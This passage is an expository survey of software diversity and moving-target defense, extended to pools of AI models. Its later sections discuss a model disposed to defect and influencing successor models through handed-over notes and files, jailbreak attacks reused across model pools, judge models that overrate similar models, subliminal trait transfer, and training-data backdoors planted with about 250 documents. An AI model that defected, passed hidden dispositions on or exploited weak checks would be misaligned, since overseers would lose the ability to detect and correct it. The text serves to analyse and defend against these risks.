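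In N-version programming, the owner hopes that the versions will have different faults. Here a tool builds in a difference that prevents certain attacks from working on both copies at once. In one design, every memory address that copy A uses begins with a 0 and every address that copy B uses begins with a 1. An attack that depends on a particular address therefore crashes the copy that lacks that address, even if the attacker knows the whole scheme.

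A second design puts a tag in front of every instruction, and each copy uses a different tag. The system checks the tag and removes it before the processor runs the instruction. Injected code can carry only one of the tags, so at least one copy will reject it.

Cox and colleagues set out two conditions for a guarantee. The first is that on normal input all copies stay in equivalent states. The second concerns attacks. Let *S*<sub>v</sub> be the state of copy *v*, and *T*<sub>v</sub>(*S*<sub>v</sub>, *p*) its next state after input *p*. Then for every input *p* in the class of attacks,

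if *T*<sub>v</sub>(*S*<sub>v</sub>, *p*) is compromised, some other copy *w* has *T*<sub>w</sub>(*S*<sub>w</sub>, *p*) in a state of alarm.

If both conditions hold, any attack in the class that takes over one copy sets off an alarm in another, so the chance that the same attack takes over both copies is zero. The copies then have the opposite weaknesses that Littlewood and Strigini thought would be better than independence.

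The two designs cover only a narrow class of attacks. The first covers attacks in which the attacker supplies a complete absolute address, but not those that use only relative positions, such as "40 bytes further on", or that overwrite part of an existing address and leave its first bit unchanged. The second covers attacks that inject complete instructions, but not those that reuse code already in the program. Neither covers logic errors, because both copies do the same wrong thing and the monitor detects no divergence.

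The guarantee also holds only if the monitor and the operating system beneath it are sound, since both copies depend on them. The first condition is hard to prove for a real program. The researchers' prototype compared the copies whenever they made a request to the operating system, such as to read a file, and the researchers relied on informal arguments about what happened in between. If a program does several things at once, its copies could behave differently because of timing alone, causing false alarms or giving an attacker an opening.

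Running everything twice costs computing power. The researchers measured an Apache server with each design.

| | Ordinary server | Two copies, separate addresses | Two copies, tagged instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time, light load | 2.35 ms | 2.77 ms | 3.02 ms |
| Response time, full load | 17.65 ms | 34.20 ms | 48.30 ms |
| Data served per second, full load | 9.70 MB | 5.06 MB | 3.55 MB |

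With light traffic, few users would notice. At full load, the owner would need almost twice as many servers for the first design and nearly three times as many for the second. The owner also loses some availability, because a detected attack stops the service until the monitor restarts it. An attacker who can't steal anything may still be able to keep the site down. Cox and colleagues counted stopping the service as a success, which is reasonable for a bank's records but less so for an emergency call center.

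Combining several designs in the same two copies can give weaker protection than each design gives alone. Cox and colleagues warned of this and proposed adding one copy for each additional difference, so that for every class of attack, some pair of copies differs only in the way meant to counter it. *Composition Challenges for Automated Software Diversity* (Davis, Larsen and colleagues, 2016) later presented combinations that attackers could defeat even though each technique was safe by itself.

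To guard against logic errors, Cox and colleagues suggested adding a third server from a different maker, such as Microsoft. It might respond differently to an attack on Apache's logic, but nobody can guarantee that, so the owner must again hope that separately written programs don't fail in the same way.

### If the next exploit is cheap

Forrest and colleagues expected attackers to pursue only the most valuable targets if they had to tailor every intrusion to one machine. The 2014 survey likewise described adjusting an attack for every version as impractical in most cases. Both judgments assume that tailoring an attack takes a lot of effort, which was a safe assumption while skilled people had to do the work.

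In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), machines found, exploited and repaired flaws without human help, some of them within seconds. DARPA then moved to real open-source software in the AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025. Ghanem reports that the finalists' systems, also working without human help, found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organizers had planted, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws and repaired 11 of them.

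Ghanem adds that the systems produced accepted patches for 68% of the planted flaws they found. The figure is probably a share of all 63 planted flaws rather than the 54 found, because 43 out of 63 rounds to 68% and no whole number out of 54 does.

The $152 is the average cost per task of finding and repairing flaws, not the price of an exploit, and it presumably leaves out what the teams spent on building their systems. An attacker also has to turn a flaw into a working attack, which on a modern machine may mean finding a leak as well. However, the contest used systems from 2025, and AI models have become much more capable since. The contest is good evidence that finding flaws has become cheap, but weaker evidence about the cost of a complete attack.

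How much this matters depends on how a given kind of diversity protects a system. Running several products works by making an attack take more effort. Suppose a break-in is worth $80,000 to an attacker, and he must defeat two products at $50,000 each. He would lose $20,000, so the second product deters him. If each exploit costs $500, he can defeat ten products for $5,000 and still profit. Cowan's estimate that a second system doubles the attacker's work could still be right, but the doubled cost would be too small to deter him. The owner would still have to pay for people who understand both systems.

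Making exploits easier to develop would also reduce the advantage that Garcia and colleagues saw in using four different servers, which is that a vendor can patch one flaw before the attacker finds the next. If the attacker can look for both flaws at once and find them within days, the vendor has much less time.

Randomized secrets hold up better against an attacker with a capable AI model. He still has to try half of the 2<sup>40</sup> positions on average, because skill doesn't narrow the search, and the target's speed limits how fast he can try them. But the model can help him find a leak that reveals the position, and then he doesn't have to search. The guarantee of an N-variant system is the least affected. No input can succeed within the class of attacks it covers, so easier discovery pushes the attacker toward logic errors and flaws in the monitor.

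Defenders can buy the same tools, and a vendor that uses them on its own program before release can remove many of the flaws that attackers would have found. Uniformity helps here because one search and one patch serve every user of a common product, whereas an owner with four products depends on four vendors to do the same work. When flaws are easier to find, part of the case for running several products instead of a well-maintained monoculture is therefore weaker.

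The defender, though, has to find a flaw, repair it without breaking anything and get the repair onto every machine, while the attacker needs only one flaw that has not gone through all three steps. If 43 is the right number of patches, the contest systems found 11 planted flaws that they did not successfully repair, and an attacker with the same systems would have found those too. Varying each copy of a program makes the last two steps harder. Larsen and colleagues list patching and error reporting as open problems for diversified software, since a patch or crash report written for one copy may not match another.

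Nor does faster discovery help on machines whose owners don't install the result, as happened with Slammer.

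## Trials and models of moving-target defense

Moving-target defense leaves a system's flaws in place and keeps changing the system around them, in the hope that an attacker's knowledge goes out of date before he can use it.

The US government took up the idea in its National Cyber Leap Year, launched in October 2008. Officials asked engineers and researchers for ways to "change the game" instead of putting more effort into patching, and drew five themes from 238 responses. One had the slogan "Attacks only work once if at all". The *National Cyber Leap Year Summit 2009 Co-Chairs' Report* (2009), published by NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, explains that computers keep the same addresses, software and settings for long periods, so attackers can study them at leisure and reuse the same attack.

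According to the same report, a moving target needs a space to move in and a mechanism that moves it. Spare components provide the space if they differ from one another. The mechanism can follow a schedule or react to events such as a suspected intrusion.

NITRD also listed moving targets among its research themes, and the Department of Homeland Security made them one of 14 technical topics, according to CPS-VO, an online hub for research on cyber-physical systems. A strategic plan for federal cybersecurity research followed in December 2011 (NITRD, 2014).

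### What can move

Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory cataloged moving-target techniques in *Survey of Cyber Moving Target Techniques* (Okhravi, Rabe and Mayberry, 2013) and updated the catalog in *Survey of Cyber Moving Targets* (Ward, Gomez and colleagues, 2018). The second edition describes 89 techniques, 52 of them new. The catalog and a shorter review by Okhravi, Hobson and colleagues (2014) both sort the techniques by the part of the system that changes. The weaknesses below come from the review.

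| What changes | Example | A main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Machines get new addresses at short intervals | Public services have to stay easy to find |
| Platform | An application moves among different operating systems | Each added platform may be the one with a flaw |
| Runtime environment | ASLR | Leaks reveal the layout, and some parts often stay fixed |
| Software | A compiler produces differing copies of a program | It is hard to guarantee that all copies do the same job |
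| Data | The system scrambles the numbers that identify users | Few formats are in common use, and each new one needs new code |

Some of these techniques don't involve movement over time. Okhravi, Streilein and Bauer (2016), in *Moving Target Techniques*, point out that a diversified copy of a program may never change once installed. Such copies create artificial diversity among machines, but an attacker can study any one machine for as long as they like.

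According to the 2014 review, movement is useful only if it includes every part the attack could use, happens before the attacker can act on what he has seen, and is hard to predict. Ward and colleagues list four ways to defeat it. An attacker can use a method that works wherever the target moves, predict the next position, limit the possible positions (by filling up memory, for instance), or switch the movement off.

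Whether changing a machine's network address helps depends on the attack. It puts a prepared list of targets out of date, so it could have removed the head start that the Witty worm may have got from such a list. But it would have done nothing against Slammer, which tried addresses at random and was as likely to hit a machine at its new address as at its old one. And if a machine has a public name, an attacker can use the name to look up its new address.

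### When a changing secret helps

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses*, Evans, Nguyen-Tuong and Knight examine how much movement adds to a defense that already relies on a random secret. They model an attacker who knows of a flaw but must learn a secret key before he can exploit it. The attack fails if the defender changes the key before the attacker finishes.

An attacker who can only guess needs (*N* + 1)/2 guesses on average to find a fixed key with *N* possible values, as in the attack by Shacham and colleagues. If the defender changes the key after every guess, each guess succeeds with probability 1/*N*, and the average rises to *N*. Changing the key therefore at most doubles the average number of guesses. In that attack, it would have raised the average time from 216 seconds to a little over seven minutes.

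The gain is smaller still against an attacker who makes only a few guesses at each machine. After *N*/10 guesses, he has a 10% chance of success against a fixed key and a 9.5% chance against a changing one.

Moving the target helps much more when an attacker has to collect a secret in pieces. One form of instruction-set randomization uses a four-byte key. Guessing the whole key at once could take 2<sup>32</sup> tries, or about 4 billion. But Sovarel and colleagues showed that an attacker can sometimes work out such a key piece by piece, because the server responds differently when a piece is right. If he can test one byte at a time, each with 256 possible values, he needs at most 1,024 tries and 514 on average.

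Now let the defender change the key after every *m* probes. The attacker must find all four bytes within one run of *m* probes, or start again. A successful run contains four correct probes, one for each byte, and each way of placing those four in the run corresponds to exactly one of the 256<sup>4</sup> possible keys. For runs of up to 259 probes, the chance of success is therefore

*P*(*m*) = *m*(*m* − 1)(*m* − 2)(*m* − 3) / (24 × 256<sup>4</sup>)

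and he needs about *m*/*P*(*m*) probes on average. This gives the following figures.

| Key changes after | Chance of success within 1,024 probes | Average number of probes |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 514 |
| 100 probes | 0.9% | 110,000 |
| 50 probes | 0.1% | 930,000 |
| 25 probes | 0.01% | 8.5 million |
| 4 probes | 0.000006% | 17 billion |

Evans and colleagues still call changing the key every 50 or 100 probes ineffective, because a persistent attacker's chance of success soon exceeds 90%. If the key changed every 100 probes, an attacker sending about 150 probes a second, the rate in the attack by Shacham and colleagues, would reach 90% in 28 minutes.

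Faster changes are feasible. Evans and colleagues report that changing instruction-set keys every 100 milliseconds slowed programs by 14% on average. At 150 probes a second, an attacker would get only 15 probes at each key, and the attack would take more than three days on average instead of about three seconds. But at 1,500 probes a second, it would take only about 21 seconds. The chance of success against each key grows with roughly the fourth power of the number of probes, so limiting incoming requests is as important as changing keys quickly.

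Few attacks have this step-by-step form. If one leak reveals the whole key, software can build the exploit automatically, and the defender has only the time of two network round trips to change the key. Changing the key adds no protection against attacks that don't need it or that trick the program into applying it to the attacker's own data.

### Rotating among platforms

Movement can also make a system less safe. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Dynamic Platform Techniques as a Defensive Mechanism*, Okhravi, Riordan and Carter (2014) moved a running application among up to five platforms, each with a different operating system. The application stayed on each platform for 40 to 60 seconds, then moved to another at random.

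The team attacked the system with two real exploits that disable a machine. One worked on Gentoo, the other worked on Fedora and CentOS, and neither worked on Debian or FreeBSD. In each 15-minute trial, one or both exploits became available at a random moment and reached every platform in the pool at once. The attacker's goal was to keep the application's current platform disabled continuously for a set time. The team ran 300 trials for each pool size and measured the share of time in which the attacker met this goal.

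Adding platforms made the attacker more successful for goals between 60 and 120 seconds but less successful for longer goals. The researchers were so surprised that they first suspected a mistake in the data.

The explanation is that a short attack needs only one vulnerable platform, and a larger pool is more likely to contain one. A long attack needs several vulnerable platforms in a row. With three of the five vulnerable, the first is vulnerable with probability 3/5. Because the application never stays put, each later one is vulnerable with probability 2/4 if the one before it was. The chance that *k* in a row are vulnerable is

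(3/5) × (1/2)<sup>*k* − 1</sup>

An attacker who misses the first opportunity can wait for another. Okhravi and colleagues also derived a formula for the average number of platforms the application visits before a long enough run occurs. If the application spends 50 seconds on each platform, the formula gives these times.

| Vulnerable platforms needed in a row | Chance that a given run succeeds | Average time until one does |
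|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | about 1 minute |
| 2 | 30% | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 3.75% | 43 minutes |
| 10 | 0.12% | 24 hours |

If the owner had instead picked one of the five platforms at random and stayed on it, there would have been a 40% chance that neither exploit ever worked. Rotation gives up that chance of complete safety in exchange for delay. That is a bad trade if a few seconds of control can do irreversible damage, such as crashing a satellite, the researchers' example. It is a better one if harm builds up slowly and somebody is likely to notice the attack within the hour.

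Adding a platform to the rotation can raise or lower the attacker's chance of success. Suppose the attacker needs control for more than half the time, and the owner picks the pool at random from the same five platforms. The attacker's chance is 60% with one platform in the pool, 30% with two, 70% with three, 40% with four and 100% with all five. The chance is lower with two or four because the attacker fails when exactly half the pool is vulnerable.

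Running three platforms at once and taking a vote didn't help against short attacks either. Seven of the ten possible sets of three contain at least two vulnerable platforms, so the attacker could win the vote 70% of the time, compared with a 60% chance of controlling a platform running alone.

The most effective addition was cleanup, which restores each idle platform to its original state before the application returns. With cleanup, the attacker never met a goal that required more than 60 seconds of unbroken control, even when the team relaunched the exploits every 20 seconds on average. Cleanup doesn't require different platforms, and some systems rotate among identical machines just to clean them. However, an attacker who doesn't need unbroken control, such as a thief copying files, could resume after each interruption, as long as the exploit worked on some of the platforms.

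### How far to trust the trials

The test bed used real operating systems and exploits, but the exploits arrived at random times and the attacker could not adapt. A human attacker could have waited for a vulnerable platform to become active, or looked for a flaw in Debian after learning that it was in the pool. The figures for long attacks may therefore be too favorable to rotation. On the other hand, the team assumed that an attacker could reach all the idle platforms and disable every vulnerable one at once, which a better-separated system would prevent.

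Okhravi and colleagues then simulated their model and compared the results with the measurements. The mean squared errors correspond to typical gaps of about two percentage points, so the model fits the test-bed results well. That agreement can't show how a real attacker would behave, because the simulation and the trials assume the same attacker. In *Quantitative Analysis of Active Cyber Defenses Based on Temporal Platform Diversity*, Carter, Okhravi and Riordan (2014) analyzed platform rotation with four methods.

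Two models by Anderson and Mitchell, in *Parameterizing Moving Target Defenses*, both show that some settings of a moving-target defense reduce security, and that some are the best possible for the attacker. An owner who turns on such a defense without working out the timing could therefore be less secure than before.

Other groups have tried to measure benefits and drawbacks together. Donovan, McLamb and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Moving Target Technology*, combined analysis, simulation and experiments. Taylor, Zaffarano and colleagues (2016), in *Automated Effectiveness Evaluation of Moving Target Defenses*, tested two network defenses against an attack that spread and stole data, and measured their effects on both the attack and the network's ordinary work. It is right to measure both, because a defense has failed if it stops attackers by making the network unusable.

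Researchers can test the defense harder by attacking it themselves. The 2016 Lincoln Laboratory overview reports what an attacker can learn about a diversified copy of Linux's main library by timing a server's responses. For 45% of the library's functions, a single timing value narrowed the function's identity to ten or fewer candidates. Okhravi and colleagues concluded that such defenses need to re-randomize periodically. The measurement shows that the defense's secrets lose their value under attack, but it doesn't show how often the defender would have to replace them.

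The least evidence comes from deployment. In 2014 Okhravi and colleagues wrote that most of the techniques they knew of existed only in academic papers and had never been tested in the real world. The main exception was ASLR, which usually keeps a program's memory layout fixed while the program runs.

One likely reason is that the defense is difficult and expensive to run. Moving a running application to another operating system is hard because its open files, network connections and half-finished work have to move with it. The system used in the test bed adds state-saving instructions to the program, pauses it, and repeats part of its work on the new machine. The code that manages these moves can contain flaws, and moving too often can interrupt the service. The owner also has to maintain every platform in the pool, the same expense that led companies to standardize.

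### Rotating AI models

None of these trials involved AI models, but their logic can be applied to an organization that rotates several models through one critical role.

The first kind of attacker is an outsider who looks for an input that makes a particular model misbehave. Rotating among five models interrupts him, but each model comes back unchanged, so he can carry on where he left off. The large gains in the table of key changes therefore don't apply, because a random key never needs to be reused. Changing a model's instructions or settings might do more to disrupt an attack that depends on their exact wording, provided there are many versions and he can't predict the next one.

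A model disposed to defect doesn't have to search for anything. Suppose one of five models has this disposition and acts on it whenever it holds the role. An organization that picks one model at random and keeps it has a 20% chance of picking the bad one. If the organization rotates through all five, the bad model is certain to get a turn, although it holds the role only a fifth of the time. Rotation therefore makes harm more likely when a single action, such as sending a payment or opening a valve, is enough to cause it. Rotation helps if the harm takes longer than one turn and the next model doesn't continue it. Rewording the bad model's instructions doesn't help if it would defect under any wording.

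The material passed from one model to the next then matters as much as the schedule. The 2014 review warns that transferring an application's full state may let an attacker survive the move to a new platform. For an AI system, that state could include notes, files, unfinished code and instructions to other agents, and a defecting model could use any of these to influence its successor. Erasing all of it would be the equivalent of cleanup, but the next model may need some of it to do its job.

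## Measurements of shared errors and shared weaknesses among AI models

An organization that uses several AI models for one role, whether they take turns or vote, benefits only if the models fail on different inputs. Researchers can check this for ordinary errors because public tests record every answer that hundreds of models give to the same questions. Weaknesses that an attacker could use are harder to measure, and the evidence so far comes from small sets of models.

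### The same wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two collections of answers to multiple-choice questions. One came from HELM, a test suite from Stanford University, and contained 71 language models' answers to 14,042 questions. The other came from Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models, and contained 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, the team counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

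Each HELM question has three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrong would choose the same option a third of the time if they picked at random. On average, they did so 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, which lowers the chance rate to 12.7%, but the models matched 42.3% of the time. In both collections, nearly every pair of models matched more often than chance.

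Kim and colleagues then estimated how much of this agreement is associated with having the same maker, the same basic architecture or high accuracy. The last row of the table compares two models of average accuracy with two that are each one standard deviation more accurate.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer, for two average models from different companies | 60.2% | 39.8% |
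| Added if one company made both | 2.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Added if both have the same architecture | not available | 7.6 points |
| Added if both are more accurate | 13.5 points | 5.0 points |

On HELM, which includes the big companies' commercial models, accuracy matters about six times as much as the maker in predicting whether models share mistakes. An organization that wants the best models for a critical role will therefore tend to get models that make the same mistakes, even if it buys from different companies. On Hugging Face, where people often build new models from others, the maker and the architecture matter more.

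### Agreement beyond chance

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a score that allows for this, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

κ = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

If each model gives one answer per question, *c*<sub>obs</sub> is the fraction of questions on which the two answers match. (The full version uses the probability that each model assigns to each option, so a narrow preference counts for less than a firm one.) The other term, *c*<sub>exp</sub>, is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. For accuracies *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> and questions with *m* options,

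*c*<sub>exp</sub> = *a*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *a*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *a*<sub>2</sub>) / (*m* − 1)

The first part is the chance that both models are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they agree completely.

Suppose two models each get 85 out of 100 four-option questions right. Independent models would both be right on 72.25% of questions and share a wrong answer on 0.75%, so *c*<sub>exp</sub> is 0.73. Suppose that these two are both right on 79 questions and give the same wrong answer on 6. On another 12, only one of them is right, and on the last 3 they are wrong in different ways. They agree on 85 questions in all, so

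κ = (0.85 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73) = 0.44

Goel and colleagues applied the score to 130 models on two sets of hard questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in its group, so that similarities between a company's new models and the old ones they were built from would not inflate the result. The score rose with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among models given extra training to follow instructions. Like Kim and colleagues, the team studied models from early 2025 or before, so the results may not hold for current models.

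### Hard questions or similar models?

Models can also agree because some questions are easy and others are hard. Suppose two models know the answers to the same 80 questions out of 100 and guess at random on the other 20. Each gets 5 of its guesses right on average, for a total of 85. They agree on the 80 questions they know and, on average, on 5 of the 20 guesses, again for a total of 85. Their score is therefore 0.44, the same as before, although they share no mistaken beliefs.

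In general, if two models know the same fraction *e* of the answers and guess at the rest, the formula reduces to

κ = *e* / (1 + *e*)

The score rises from 0.29 when the models know 40% of the answers to 0.44 when they know 80%. The increase with capability that Goel and colleagues found could therefore come from question difficulty alone.

Goel and colleagues rejected this explanation because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions. But that check can miss the problem. In the guessing example, the 20 hard questions alone score 0, and the 0.44 comes entirely from mixing them with easy ones.

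Guessing does not raise the measure that Kim and colleagues used above the level expected by chance. Two models that guess will match, on average, on a third of the four-option questions they both get wrong, whereas the models in the first example match on 6 out of 9. But some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia is more likely to say Sydney than Perth. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, and that more accurate models may choose nearly right answers more often.

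Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalyzed both collections with a method that educational testers use to separate the ability of students from the difficulty of questions. In this method, the chance that model *j* gets item *i* right is

P(right) = Φ(*a*<sub>*i*</sub>*θ*<sub>*j*</sub> + *d*<sub>*i*</sub>)

Here *θ*<sub>*j*</sub> is the model's ability, *d*<sub>*i*</sub> is higher for easier items, and *a*<sub>*i*</sub> measures how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The function Φ turns the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated every answer option as a separate item, which accounts for tempting wrong answers. They then checked whether pairs of models still succeeded and failed together more often than the formula predicted.

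Excess agreement was strong, much as in the earlier studies, when the analysis assumed that all items were equally difficult. Most of it disappeared once difficulty could vary, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

*When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) reports a similar result. The median score on the measure by Goel and colleagues was 0.498, but the median correlation after adjusting for difficulty was −0.018. These figures need caution because the study is self-published on the website Future Shock, it lists "Beacon Bot" as a co-author, and readers can't rerun all of its analyses from its released data. The two numbers also measure different things, so the difference between them has no clear meaning.

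### Difficult for whom?

Jo and colleagues showed that the adjustment has its own weakness. The method has to estimate how hard a question is from how many models get it wrong. If a study tests three closely related models and they all fail the same 30 questions, the method will rate those questions as hard. Adding unrelated models that answer 20 of the 30 correctly would show that the original three share a weakness.

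A study that includes only similar models can miss their similarity. Jo and colleagues saw this in real data. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess agreement, even though one company's models probably share a good deal of training data and design. As they added models from other companies, excess agreement among the OpenAI models appeared. They got the same result with simpler programs that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. A group of 40 programs built by one method seemed independent until the researchers added programs built by other methods.

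Shared training data can make some questions hard for every model at once. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, analyze this mathematically for a simple kind of learning. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 belongs to a group that needs different treatment, and that several models learn from the same 1,000 examples. The chance that the examples include nobody from the group is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or 37%. If that happens, all the models may fail on the whole group, and retraining them on the same examples won't help. If three models each learned from a separate set of 1,000 examples, the chance that all three sets missed the group would be only 5%. This result is about an idealized problem and doesn't measure language models. But it shows why difficulty and similarity are hard to separate, since a researcher who tested only the models with shared data would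 see this group as a set of hard cases.

Jo and colleagues also prove that statistics alone can't settle the question. Any pattern of joint failures fits a statistical model in which the systems are independent, provided the researcher allows each question enough hidden properties. Researchers therefore have to decide which properties count as innocent explanations. For HELM, the team could not tell whether the models were nearly independent or too alike for the method to detect their similarity. The evidence was better for Hugging Face, where the models fell into two clusters that matched their developers and model families, and differences in subject skills did not explain the split. Jo and colleagues concluded that there was some real monoculture among these models.

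Testing people on the same questions could provide a useful comparison. If ordinary specialists easily answer questions that every model gets wrong, the difficulty must come from how the models learned. But the result would depend on which people took the test.

Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, looked at decisions about people. They gave 50 models six prediction tasks, with four versions of the prompt. The models were similar, but they rarely all excluded the same person. Even a single model's predictions varied somewhat when the prompt changed.

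Kim and colleagues found more exclusion in a simulated job market, where each firm used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3% expected if the rankings were independent. This is compatible with the earlier result. Some of the excluded applicants may have been poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, and exclusion is more common when each firm turns away three quarters of applicants.

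### Shared failures matter whatever their cause

When several AI models all get a question wrong, the harm to an organization that relies on them is the same whether the question is inherently hard, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or the AI models share a weakness.

An early study, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. Even if each model had failed on half the questions, independent errors would make all 37 fail together on only about one question in 137 billion.

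Some shared errors may come from mistakes in the test. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same answer and were marked wrong. On six of those questions, the official answer was wrong or more than one option was correct. Most of the official answers to the 160 questions were sound, but such mistakes make the models' errors look more alike than they are.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect voting. In its tests, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. As with the AI-written programs that Nogueira and colleagues tested, voting did not beat the best model, though an owner may not know in advance which model that is.

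The 15 models' vote was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, but all the models were wrong on only 1.6%. So for about 90% of the vote's errors, at least one model had the right answer, and a person who reviewed every disagreement would have had a chance to catch the error. However, 15 models may disagree so often that reviewing every disagreement would take as long as answering the questions.

How an organization should respond to a shared failure depends on the cause. If the models fail together because they are related, replacing one with an unrelated model should help. If they fail because the questions are hard for any system, the replacement will fail too, and the organization needs a person to decide or a safe way to stop.

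Shared errors also make one model less reliable as a check on another. Suppose one of the two models in the first example above judges the other by comparing answers. It approves 6 of the other model's 15 wrong answers because it gave the same wrong answers itself. If their errors were independent, it would approve fewer than 1 of the 15 on average. It also rejects 6 right answers to questions that it got wrong itself. These two kinds of mistake cancel out, so it correctly rates the other model's accuracy at 85% even though it misjudged 12 answers.

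Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges consistently overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model from Alibaba judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct but only 67% of those from a large Llama model, made by Meta, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice test, 51% to 41%. Across nine judges, Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after adjusting for accuracy. Buying a checking model from another vendor may therefore help less than it seems to, particularly if both models are highly accurate.

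### How many attacks a pool can withstand

In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure how much an attacker can reuse attacks across models. Their measure, systemic adversarial robustness, is the smallest number of distinct attacks needed to compromise a chosen share of a pool of models, divided by the number of models in the pool.

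If one attack works on three models in a pool of four and a second works on the fourth, an attacker needs two attacks to compromise them all, so the pool's robustness is 2/4 = 0.5. Compromising three quarters of the pool takes only one attack, so the robustness at that level is 0.25. If each model required a separate attack, the robustness for the whole pool would be 1. The usual measure, the fraction of models that an attacker can compromise individually, would be 100% for both pools.

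Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tested the idea on programs that recognize handwritten digits. Pools of programs with more varied designs and training took more attacks to compromise. The researchers then trained 20 varied programs on labels from a single teacher program. Afterward, an attacker needed noticeably fewer attacks to compromise 85% of the pool, although the programs were individually about as easy to attack as before.

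With language models, the researchers studied distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. They trained two pools of models, one of six and one of eight, on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, and then on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. At each stage, they estimated how many attacks it took to get harmful answers from the models, averaged over 100 harmful requests. The table gives the number of attacks before dividing by the size of the pool.

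| | Four of six models | All six | Five of eight models | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 1.620 | 3.258 | 2.720 | 5.408 |
| After training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs | 1.602 | 3.072 | 1.904 | 4.072 |
| After further training on Claude Opus 4.6 outputs | 1.080 | 1.728 | 1.800 | 3.824 |

The number needed to compromise every model fell by 47% in the smaller pool and by 29% in the larger one. The second teacher accounted for most of the drop in the smaller pool and the first teacher for most of it in the larger one, so neither teacher was consistently worse.

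The columns for four of six and five of eight show how many attacks an attacker would need to control a majority vote. In the smaller pool, the average was little more than one by the end, but it was only 1.62 even before the models had a common teacher. Five of those six models belonged to the Qwen family and the sixth was a Llama model, so the pool had little diversity to begin with. The larger pool came from five providers and was more resistant at every stage, but it also contained different models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more providers.

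These estimates depend on how strong the attacks are. The researchers searched for an attack that worked on as many models as possible, then repeated the search on the remaining models. A better search might find attacks that work on more models at once, so the true number can be lower than the estimate but not higher. A pool can look diverse only because the attacks are weak. If the search worked better on the retrained models than on the originals, that would also explain some of the decline.

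Distillation may also have lowered the numbers by weakening each model's own safeguards. In a separate pool of ten small models, training on DeepSeek-R1 outputs reduced the models' individual robustness by 5.3%, but the robustness of the pool, measured by the attacks needed to compromise 85% of it, fell by 15.0%. This suggests that weaker safeguards are not the whole explanation. A stronger test would include a pool in which each model learned from a different teacher. If that pool's robustness fell just as far, the cause would be the additional training and not the common teacher.

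All the pools were small and consisted of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The large commercial models that organizations are likely to use in critical roles may have stronger safeguards, so the percentages may not apply to them. The study is therefore better evidence that a shared teacher can give models the same weaknesses than it is of how common those weaknesses are.

### Inherited traits and poisoned data

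Distillation makes a model's lineage important, meaning the base model its developer started from and any teacher models whose outputs it learned from. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues note that DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen and Llama models, and that people have trained open models from five developers on outputs attributed to an earlier Claude Opus. A customer could buy two of these models under different brand names without knowing that they had the same teacher.

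Some inherited traits cannot be seen in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it produce sequences of numbers. They filtered the sequences to remove anything that might refer to the trait, then trained a student model on them. The student's preference for owls increased. The effect generally appeared only when the teacher and student had the same base model, or very similar ones. In other experiments, a teacher that tended to give harmful answers passed on that tendency.

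If this also happens with more serious traits, a disposition to defect could spread to other models through data that look harmless, and a person reviewing the data would find nothing to remove. Using models built on different base models should protect against this kind of spread. It would not stop a student from copying behavior plainly visible in its teacher's answers, since any model can learn from examples.

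Unrelated models can also acquire a common weakness, because many developers collect training text from the same public websites. Souly and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 documents planted in the training text were enough to create a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger they tested made the models produce gibberish. The number of documents needed hardly changed between models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), although the largest had trained on over 20 times as much text.

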